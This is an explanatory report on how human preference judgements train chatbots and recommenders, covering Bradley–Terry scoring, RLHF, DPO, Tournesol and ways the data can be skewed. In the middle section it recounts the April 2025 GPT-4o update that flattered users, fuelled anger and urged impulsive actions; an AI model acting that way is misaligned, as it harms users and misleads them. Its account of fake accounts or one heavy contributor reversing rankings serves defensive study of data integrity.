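# Collecting human judgements to align AI: data quality, contributor imbalance and secure aggregation

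## How human judgements become a training signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It can then continue almost any passage, but this does not ensure that it answers questions well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asks an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to finish a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, a gambling law and facts about the calendar for 2009. A tuned model, Tülu 3, gives only a two-sentence answer.

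Developers use human judgements to train chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare two answers and pick the better one, which they usually find much easier than writing a good answer themselves. Developers collect many of these judgements, fit a mathematical model to them, and tune the chatbot to score well on that model. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show, can use judgements in much the same way.

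In this report, a contributor is anyone whose judgements enter the database, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer or a user of a product. An item is the thing judged, such as a chatbot response or a video. A comparison is a judgement that one item is better than another, and a preference dataset is a collection of comparisons for training or testing a model.

### From one choice to a score

In another of Lambert's examples, someone tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response briskly tells them that they'll be fine and should practise their slides and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and gives them permission to rest. A contributor picks the warmer response, which adds a row to the preference dataset containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Lambert points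 out that the chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

To turn rows like this into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score s and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

If the warm and brisk responses have equal scores, the chance that a contributor picks the warm one is 50%. If the warm response scores 1 point more, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

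The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the gap between two scores from contributors' choices. If 73 out of 100 contributors pick the warm response, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The estimate is the same whether the other 27 misread the question or sincerely wanted a brisk answer, because the basic model has a single score per item and treats all departures from it as noise. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems right.

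Fitting the scores means choosing them so that the recorded choices come out as likely as possible. In practice a computer minimises a loss, a number that is large when predictions are bad. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the current scores put the warm response 1 point ahead. If the contributor chose it, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the brisk one, the loss is 1.31. The pull on the scores equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The comparison that contradicts the current scores therefore pulls almost three times as hard as the one that agrees with them. This stronger pull corrects the scores when they are wrong, but it also means that a mistaken or dishonest comparison can do disproportionate damage.

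### The reward model, and tuning against it

Contributors see only a few of the responses a chatbot could produce, so developers train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. They usually build it by replacing the last layer of a language model, which picks the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training with the loss above then adjusts the whole network. After training on thousands of comparisons like the one about the presentation, the network can score a response about a job interview that no contributor has read.

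The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity that it maximises, averaged over many prompts and responses, is

reward − β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model)

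The subtracted term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, making a response ten times as likely as it was under the starting model lowers the reward by 0.23 points. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what contributors have judged. On other text, it can give a high score to a response that no person would like.

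This recipe became famous through InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Though dated, it remains one of the best-documented cases. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. This produced about 13,000 training examples, and the team tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each; a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples instead of finding a pattern), so they kept each prompt's comparisons together and averaged the loss over them. The last stage was reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

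Contractors preferred the resulting model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to the original with 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of the people whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time. For people left out of the training, accuracy fell to 69.6%. This small drop is encouraging, though everyone in that test came from the same screened group. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

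### Skipping the reward model

RLHF is awkward to run, since it involves several large networks and a training loop that is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact best solution. For any reward r, the ideal tuned model gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that equation round and the reward appears in terms of the probabilities:

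r = β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The leftover term would be hopelessly expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model:

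loss = −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry chance for a gap of β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected one)

The log-ratio is the logarithm in the equation above. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses about the presentation are 100 tokens long. Tuning makes each token of the warm response 5% more likely and each token of the brisk one 5% less likely. Added up over 100 tokens, these small changes give log-ratios of about 4.9 and −5.1. Multiplying the difference of about 10 by β gives 1, which again corresponds to a 73% probability that the warm response is preferred.

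Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the standard method in experiments on summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The change matters less than it sounds for anyone running a database of judgements, because DPO uses the same comparisons and relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption. However, it doesn't produce a separate reward model that a team could test for odd scores before changing the chatbot.

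### The same idea in recommenders

A video platform ranks thousands of candidate videos by predicting something about each, often whether the viewer will click or how long they will watch. Clicks and watch times are plentiful, and viewers provide them without extra effort. But they record what held a person's attention, which may not be what the person would endorse on reflection.

The alternative is to ask people which of two videos the platform should recommend more, and to fit scores to their answers. If people watch a misleading video about a miracle diet for nine minutes on average and a sober lecture on nutrition for four, ranking by watch time puts the diet video first. But if 73 out of 100 people who have seen both say the lecture deserves recommending, the Bradley–Terry model scores the lecture about one point higher. Both measurements are correct, but they measure different things.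 Tournesol, a volunteer project, collects comparisons of YouTube videos to measure which ones people think deserve recommending.

Videos are simpler to score than chatbot responses, since each video can have its own score without any neural network. However, a video that nobody has compared has no reliable score. These judgements are nearly always sparse, meaning that each contributor has judged only a small fraction of the items.

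### What human judgements are for in 2026

RLHF is now only part of tuning. In the February 2026 edition of Lambert's book, it is the main part of one of three stages. An earlier stage trains the model to imitate good answers. The other uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code, with no human judgement involved. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, while reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need human data and can be opaque.

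Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a response, fall between the two. Another language model checks each criterion, and the training program adds up the results. This extends automatic grading to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it depends strongly on the model doing the checking. Rubrics can also draw on human choices. *C2* (2026) describes a system that learns to write rubrics from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and observes that most earlier work took its rubrics from human annotators or commercial models.

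Language models also compare responses themselves, which is called AI feedback. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more and of one AI comparison at under a cent. His book's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias, so AI errors are consistent and lean in the same direction. "Low bias" is generous, since the same book lists human weaknesses that pass into models, namely preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model judges responses against written principles. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that such methods move decisions from the many people who supply data to the few who write the instructions.

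How much of each the newest models use is not public. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for work at the frontier of what models can do, for establishing the correct answers used to test them, and for guiding training. Lambert also says that nobody has properly studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a finished product or a chatbot's personality.

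### Where the judgements come from

Paid annotators supply most of the data for the best-known chatbots. An employer can test them before hiring, write detailed instructions and ask for judgements on the prompts that need them. OpenAI did all of this for InstructGPT. But the groups tend to be small. Ziems and colleagues cite a safety dataset from Peking University that relied on 28 annotators. A paid annotator also usually judges an answer to somebody else's question and has to guess what that person wanted.

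Volunteer projects can attract many contributors, who are often enthusiastic. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a public dataset of chatbot conversations, drew over 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers selected themselves, and a small number of very active ones produced a significant share of the data. English and Spanish were the dominant languages, and the project needed spam labels, human moderators and a "Trollboard" that ranked the contributors who drew the most complaints. Ziems and colleagues warn that such open calls favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people in industrialised countries.

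Users of a finished product also provide judgements, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choosing between two chatbot responses shown side by side. They know what they meant by their questions, and those questions reflect real use. But they receive no instructions, may press a button for any reason or none, and may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Lambert reports that researchers are still debating whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers. A lone thumbs-up does not compare two responses, so it does not fit the Bradley–Terry loss, although other training methods accept it. Some companies use these signals to evaluate models but not to train them.

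### Three ways the data can go wrong

The loss treats every comparison alike, whatever its source, because it has no term for who made the comparison or why. If 100 different people each made a comparison like the earlier one between the warm and brisk responses, and 73 chose the warm response, the fitted gap would be about 1.

The answers may be unreliable. If a fifth of those people had clicked at random, about 68 choices would favour warmth and the gap would shrink to 0.77. The order would stay the same, but the scores would understate how strong people's preferences are.

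Some contributors may submit far more comparisons than others. Suppose brisk answers are losing 27 to 73, and one person who likes them submits 50 more comparisons, all sincere. Brisk answers now lead 77 to 73, so a single contributor has reversed the ranking.

Some contributors may also be hostile. Suppose 50 fake accounts, each casting one vote for briskness, replace the tireless person. The count is still 77 to 73 and the fitted scores are identical, but the remedy has to be different, because a limit on how much each account can contribute would restrain the tireless person but not the fake accounts.

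## Why build a controlled database of judgements

Fifty fake accounts can reverse a ranking if nothing stops them from adding comparisons. The founders of Tournesol, the volunteer project that scores YouTube videos, think this weakness makes most of today's influential algorithms unsafe. The project's white paper, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), states that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted".

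### The argument

A recommender or chatbot learns from its data, so one trained on discriminatory text will repeat or favour such text. This matters because recommenders influence what so many people see. According to the white paper, people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2019, and 70% of that viewing came from recommendations.

Anyone who can add to the data can therefore steer the algorithm. Much of the data comes from the open web, which is easy to add to. Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in a single year. Some learning methods can tolerate a minority of contributors who behave arbitrarily, a property known as Byzantine resilience. But Hoang and colleagues stress that no method can protect an algorithm when most of its sources are malicious.

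They conclude that safe learning algorithms first require a large, secure and trustworthy database of human judgements. They knew of no such database in 2021, so they inferred that no learning algorithm could yet be safe.

That last step is the weakest. Uncontrolled data is a good reason to withhold trust, but a model trained on it may still behave well. Control also doesn't require a crowd, since OpenAI controlled its InstructGPT data by choosing the 40 or so contractors who produced it. The premises show that somebody has to control the training data, but not that it should be a large public database. The white paper's reasons for a public database are mostly political. Platforms have taken over decisions about what the public sees from lawmakers, journalists, teachers and health officials, and Tournesol is meant to give such groups a say in those decisions again.

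### What Tournesol collects

Tournesol is an open-source website run by a Swiss association. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the better one. By default, the contributor compares them on only one criterion, "should be largely recommended". This concerns what other people should see, which may differ from what the contributor enjoyed.

Anyone can open a Tournesol account. Tournesol controls the database by using trust scores to reduce the influence of fake accounts, and by using a scoring algorithm that limits how far one person can move a video's score. Anyone can download the comparisons that contributors choose to make public and reuse them with attribution.

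In August 2023 the database held over 137,000 comparisons from 7,000 contributors, covering 27,000 videos. The September 2024 revision of a technical paper about the platform, also called *Tournesol* (2022), reports over 190,000 comparisons, 10,000 active users and 35,000 videos. That is an average of about 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. But 35,000 videos make about 612 million possible pairs, so contributors had compared at most about one pair in 3,200.

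The project is still active, though small. In May 2026, Tournesol's Firefox extension had 1,680 users. The research also continues. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to score items from comparisons and ordinary ratings together, and three of its five authors belong to the Tournesol association.

### A bad update with no attacker

In April 2025, ordinary ChatGPT users unintentionally helped to steer a model through its data, which shows that outsiders can have this influence without being attackers.

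On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, tending to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions three days later, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

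The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, made in the same update, may also have contributed, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its first statement, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

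An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid response 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs data gives them 0 and 2. The training program multiplies the thumbs score by a weight and adds the result to the primary reward. With a weight of 0.4, the candid response wins by 2 to 1.8. If the developer raises the weight to 0.6, the flattering one wins by 2.2 to 2, even though no user has lied or clicked more often.

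OpenAI could have caught the problem before release, because some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the user feedback and test results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The episode supports a stronger form of the white paper's premise, because the data steered the model without anyone attacking it. But it also weakens the case for the proposed remedy. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that fake accounts were involved, so better identity checks would probably have changed nothing. The problem was the kind of feedback the buttons collected and how much weight OpenAI gave it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) draws on a 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users to argue that such buttons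 encourage quick, individual reactions and discourage discussion. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. People can also misuse the buttons on purpose.

Tournesol's question invites more thought than a thumbs-up does. Hoang and colleagues also want to separate people's instinctive preferences from their "volitions", or what they would prefer to prefer. To help, the site records how long contributors take to answer and how they move the sliders. It is unclear whether any of this would have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

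### Necessary or sufficient?

Control over the data may be necessary for a safe system without being sufficient. It is plausibly necessary for any system that learns from people what is good, because nobody can vouch for such a system if strangers can change the data it learns from.

The second claim is false, and Hoang and colleagues don't make it in the white paper. They say it is unclear how best to use their database for alignment, which means giving an algorithm an objective that is safe and desirable to pursue. One obstacle is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or programs optimise for it. If YouTube ranked videos by Tournesol score, the makers of the miracle-diet video would have a reason to wear lab coats in their next one to look more credible. GPT-4o illustrates the difference between the two claims, since OpenAI chose every reward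 signal and every weight itself and still released a model that it had to withdraw.

### Could AI judges replace the crowd?

Recruiting thousands of people may seem pointless if a language model can follow written principles to compare two responses for under a cent. OpenAI already had such principles in 2025 in its Model Spec, which described how its models should behave and explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI still released the bad update because no test before release checked for sycophancy. An AI judge given the Model Spec might have noticed the problem, so the episode supports better testing more than it supports recruiting crowds.

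Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give more direct evidence in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a large model damage answers to 500 difficult prompts in four ways each, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The same model wrote "user feedback" explaining how to fix each fault. It and a small model then revised the answers with and without the feedback, and a stronger model checked whether the fault was gone. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations.

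Next, they asked an AI judge to compare the two revisions directly. The last column of the table is limited to cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, so that revision was always the right choice.

| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, damaged answers | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Small, damaged answers | 49% | 81% | 81% |
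| Large, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every setting, but the AI judge often failed to detect the improvement. The judge could also declare a tie, so not every failure was a vote for the faulty answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones, and that the judge tended to favour stylistic changes. AI judges may therefore undervalue human feedback, which matters to anyone using them to decide whether it is worth collecting.

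The feedback on the damaged answers came from a model with exact information about the faults, so it was far better than what most users would write. Feedback that said only that the answer was wrong, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised the share of faults fixed by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. The results from real conversations are more relevant but less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a fault was gone agreed only weakly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). The experiment also tested revision, not training.

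The title's claim that models cannot detect this signal is too strong. The small model chose correctly in 68% of cases when it judged its own revisions, while a more capable judge chose correctly in 81% of the same cases. The errors therefore depend partly on the judge's ability, and better models may make fewer of them.

They would still not settle every question. A good enough model could find the errors in the damaged answers, such as the name of the wrong software library, without help. But whether the nutrition lecture deserves a larger audience than the diet video also depends on what people value. A model can predict what people would answer, but the prediction needs checking against real people. It can instead apply a written principle, but then whoever wrote the principle makes the decision.

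### Could automatic checks replace judges?

Automatically checked rewards avoid the problem of hostile contributors and are usually the better choice where they work. For example, fake accounts can't make a failing program pass its tests. But automatic checks can't determine whether a video deserves to reach millions of people, or whether a chatbot should tell a panicking person to rest.

Developers therefore combine several signals. When choosing rewards, OpenAI says it considers factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. A program can check whether some answers are correct, but someone still has to decide how much correctness should count relative to the other factors.

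### What if YouTube ignores it?

YouTube has no obligation to use Tournesol's scores. Tournesol partly works around this with browser extensions that show its scores and recommendations on YouTube's pages without the company's help. But the extensions only reach people who install them, and the Firefox version has 1,680 users, a tiny number compared with YouTube's audience.

In 2021, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered another reason to build the database. Lê Nguyên Hoang, the white paper's first author, thought it quite likely that YouTube's recommender would become an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, within about ten years. If it did, Tournesol would be a direct attempt to align it. One commenter, who so far looks right, doubted that a much larger recommender could earn back its running costs and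 thought that a company trying to build general intelligence would get there first.

The post's other argument has held up better. A large public database containing both honest mistakes and real attacks would let researchers test their methods on realistic data, even if YouTube never used it.

### Are there enough volunteers?

A random sample of ten thousand people is large enough to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no poll question to within about one percentage point. But Tournesol's contributors chose themselves, and Hoang and colleagues expected young, technology-minded men to be over-represented. More volunteers of the same kind would not fix that. The contributors also spread their comparisons over 35,000 videos, so many scores are based on only a few comparisons.

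The white paper suggests predicting scores for unrated videos from their captions or channels, and giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Both methods would allow broader conclusions from the same data, but they would rely more on assumptions about people who never took part.

A government, not just a small association, can run a public database. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA* a French government service that collects French-language prompts and people's preferences between chatbots. They built it because human preference data is scarce, and largely private, in many languages other than English.

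## What contributors are asked to judge

A database of human judgements contains only answers to the question contributors were asked, however many people contribute. Tournesol asks which of two videos should be recommended more. A chatbot company may just ask which of two responses is better, and "better" can mean several things.

### Preferred, obedient or fit for everyone

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to start fasting and wants the answer in under 50 words. It produces three responses:

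- a 40-word list of steps
- a witty 300-word explanation with plenty of detail about metabolism
- a 70-word list of steps, with a warning that people with diabetes should see a doctor first

A contributor who loves physiology might prefer the witty response, though only the 40-word list follows the instructions. If the chatbot will give the same answer to a million people, the contributor may think it should give the one with the warning. All three judgements are sincere, but a database that recorded each of them as "better" would mix up personal preference, adherence to instructions and suitability for a wide audience.

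OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares what people prefer with what written instructions require. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference. A language model then ranked the same responses by how well they followed OpenAI's Model Spec. The human and model rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model had learned from human preference data, which may have raised the agreement.

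In the study, OpenAI did not ask participants which responses would be best for society. It notes that they judged individual prompts without necessarily considering wider effects, such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. OpenAI's staff considered those effects themselves when they decided which of the public's suggestions to adopt.

A fixed correction can't convert answers to one kind of question into answers to another, because the difference between them can vary by country. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports a study that asked people about their own choices and about what is socially appropriate. Participants in Brazil and India were more willing to follow personal preferences themselves than to call this appropriate, while those in the United States and South Africa were less willing to do it than to call it appropriate.

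### What each form of answer reveals

The form of the answer matters as well as the question.

| Form | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Work for the contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which item is better | How much better, and whether either is good | Take in two items and click |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and by how much | Whether either is good | Take in two items and judge the difference |
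| Rating on a scale | Roughly how good an item is | Small differences, especially among the best items | Take in one item, but use the scale consistently |
| Ranking | The order of several items | The size of the gaps | Take in every item and sort them |
| Written criterion | A reason that can apply to new items | How much the reason matters, unless people also rate it | Put the reason into words |

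A bare choice between two responses doesn't record how strongly the contributor prefers one, and this omission can be serious. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models tested on three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other has slightly better style on the remaining two, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins puts the stylish model ahead by two to one. They prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the most preferred model.

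The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each item. It would therefore treat an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice as equally bad, because almost everyone would reject either one. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so they don't show how often people would choose one over the other.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 of these judgements. Contributors said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. On new examples, a model trained on the amounts predicted people's answers with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on amounts. The payments were also hypothetical. But training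 on the amounts improved results on separate benchmarks too, so the few extra seconds seem worthwhile.

The evidence is mixed on whether ratings are easier to give than comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which included guessing people's ages from photographs and judging advertising slogans. Workers finished the comparison version faster in every experiment, with median times of 31 to 316 seconds against 70 to 525 for ratings. Subtracting one rating from another also often gave noisier comparisons than asking for them directly. However, comparisons may not be faster for items that take longer to examine than a photograph, since comparing two half-hour videos means watching both.

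Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more closely on the order when they compared paintings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced closer agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. A comparison can't establish that a painting deserves 4 out of 5, so the researchers used the ratings on which experts agreed to fix the scale. Some language-model datasets now include both kinds of judgement too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains 31,250 human judgements, made up of ratings from 1 to 5 and comparisons marked as strong or weak.

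### From slider positions to scores

Tournesol's slider runs from −10 to 10, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot handle the positions in between. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to include them.

Divide the slider position by 10 to get r, which lies between −1 and 1, and let positive values favour item a. The model starts from an assumption about how people would compare two equally good items. Tournesol assumes that they would be equally likely to choose any position. If a's score is higher than b's by a gap g, the model multiplies the likelihood of each position by exp(r × g) and rescales. This gives the density

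p(r given g) = g × exp(r × g) / (2 sinh g)

where sinh g is short for (exp(g) − exp(−g)) / 2. A gap of 1 gives an average slider position of 3.1, and a gap of 2 gives 5.4. The chance that the slider ends up on a's side is the same as in ordinary Bradley–Terry, so a gap of 1 still means 73%. The extension adds a prediction about how far the slider will move.

The model also needs a prior, an assumption about the scores before anyone has compared anything. Here it is a bell curve centred on zero, which makes extreme scores unlikely. *Tournesol*, the technical paper about the platform, describes how the site fits each contributor's scores separately by minimising

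loss = 0.01 × (sum of squared scores) + sum over comparisons of [log(sinh g / g) − r × g]

If a contributor compares only the nutrition lecture and the miracle-diet video, and puts the slider at 6 in favour of the lecture, the comparison alone would give a gap of 2.40 between their scores. The prior shrinks this gap to 2.25, so the lecture scores about 1.12 and the diet video −1.12. The prior matters much more when the slider is at its end, 10, where the comparison alone would make the gap grow without limit but the prior keeps it to 10.

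The loss has exactly one lowest point, so anyone who repeats the calculation on the same comparisons should get the same scores. Each comparison's term curves upwards as the gap changes, so their sum can't have two separate valleys. Without the penalty on squared scores, many sets of scores could still tie for the lowest loss, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the gaps. The penalty prevents such ties because it curves upwards in every direction.

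Fageot and colleagues also prove that the scores are monotone, meaning that judging an item more favourably never lowers its score. If the contributor moves the slider from 6 to 8, the lecture's score rises and the diet video's falls. Other items' scores change only because comparisons link them to those two, and these indirect changes can never outweigh the direct effect of moving the slider.

The guarantee covers only changes to an existing comparison, so a new comparison can lower the winner's score. Suppose other comparisons have put the lecture 3 points ahead of the diet video, so the model predicts a slider position of 6.7. If the contributor then compares them directly and sets the slider to 3, the lecture's score falls. This is reasonable, because a mild preference is evidence against a large gap, but it may surprise people who think of each comparison as a vote.

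Tournesol uses 21 slider positions as a compromise between precision and simplicity. In simulations with 500 items, the error in the scores fell as the number of positions grew. However, the simulated answers came from the researchers' own model, and real people may not use 21 positions as consistently.

Monotonicity is harder to keep when a model predicts scores for items that nobody has compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a video's score is a weight multiplied by its number of jokes, and a contributor prefers a video with one joke to a video with two. The model then lowers the weight. This reduces the preferred video's score too, though by less than the other's, and a video with no jokes may overtake it even though nobody has judged the video with no jokes.

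They prove that some ways of describing items avoid this problem. For example, a video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. Language models have no such guarantee. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observe that training on a preference for one response can make a model less likely to write it. For methods including DPO, they prove only that, roughly, a small update widens the preferred response's lead over the rejected one.

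### Combining comparisons and ratings

Many platforms already have both comparisons and ratings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot et al., February 2026) presents SCoRa, a model that learns from both by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. The model learns the imaginary item's score from the data, and this score is the threshold between good and bad ratings. If the threshold is 1 and the lecture's score is 3, a rating of the lecture follows the same formula as a comparison between two items whose scores differ by 2.

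The loss gains one term for each rating and a penalty on the threshold, so it still has a unique minimum. Raising a rating never shrinks the item's lead over the threshold, and strengthening a comparison never shrinks the winner's lead over the loser. If answers have a maximum value, adding or removing one has a limited effect on the scores.

All the experiments used invented scores for 100 items and simulated answers. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the program chose items at random, mixing them did not help. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split recovered the scores about equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead.

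The mixture did better than either form alone in a setting closer to a recommender, where getting the best items right matters most. A few items were far better than the rest, and the accuracy measure gave much more weight to high scores. The program collected ratings first and then chose mostly highly rated items for comparison. A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. In the most striking result, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either form alone and over 0.9 for the mixture. Spending as little as 10% of the budget on one form and the rest on the other was enough to get most of this gain.

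Ratings take little effort and quickly find the promising items, but they measure each one against the same threshold, so they separate the very best items poorly. Comparisons among those items do this better. Some of the gain over using comparisons alone could have come from choosing pairs better, since the comparison-only version chose its pairs at random. Fageot and colleagues checked this by using comparisons in the opening round as well, and starting with ratings still gave the best result.

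The 0.9 figure depends on an unrealistic amount of data. The budget was 100,000 units, which, split evenly, would give 500 ratings of every item and 6,250 comparisons. Fageot and colleagues say that collecting several independent ratings of one item from the same person seems unrealistic. The assumed costs also conflict with the Mechanical Turk times, although the costs are more plausible for long videos. The experiments are a good reason to test a mixture on real contributors, but they don't show how large the benefit would be.

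### Asking for reasons

Neither ratings nor comparisons explain why someone preferred an item, and what people say they value in general may be a poor guide to their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 chatbot responses. Someone who valued creativity, for example, tended to prefer models that other people considered creative. But people showed no similar preference for individual responses that did better on measures of the quality calculated from the text. Features the survey had not mentioned, including length and formatting, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as those measures. Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. This suggests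 asking people for their criteria for a particular response rather than their general values.

In OpenAI's study, participants ranked four responses to a prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the results into a public dataset. They used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1", which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

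The full version keeps all of these criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even when they conflict. The core version has up to four per prompt. Language models and human reviewers created it by merging duplicates and choosing highly rated criteria that were compatible with one another.

In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

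The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 9 contributes 9 points, because nobody else saw it. One person's strong opinion can therefore count for almost as much as the moderate opinion of 16 people. The core score is the share of criteria that the response satisfies.

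To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, and used 140 of the prompts. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt: the previous favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally more helpful. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average order on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the core.

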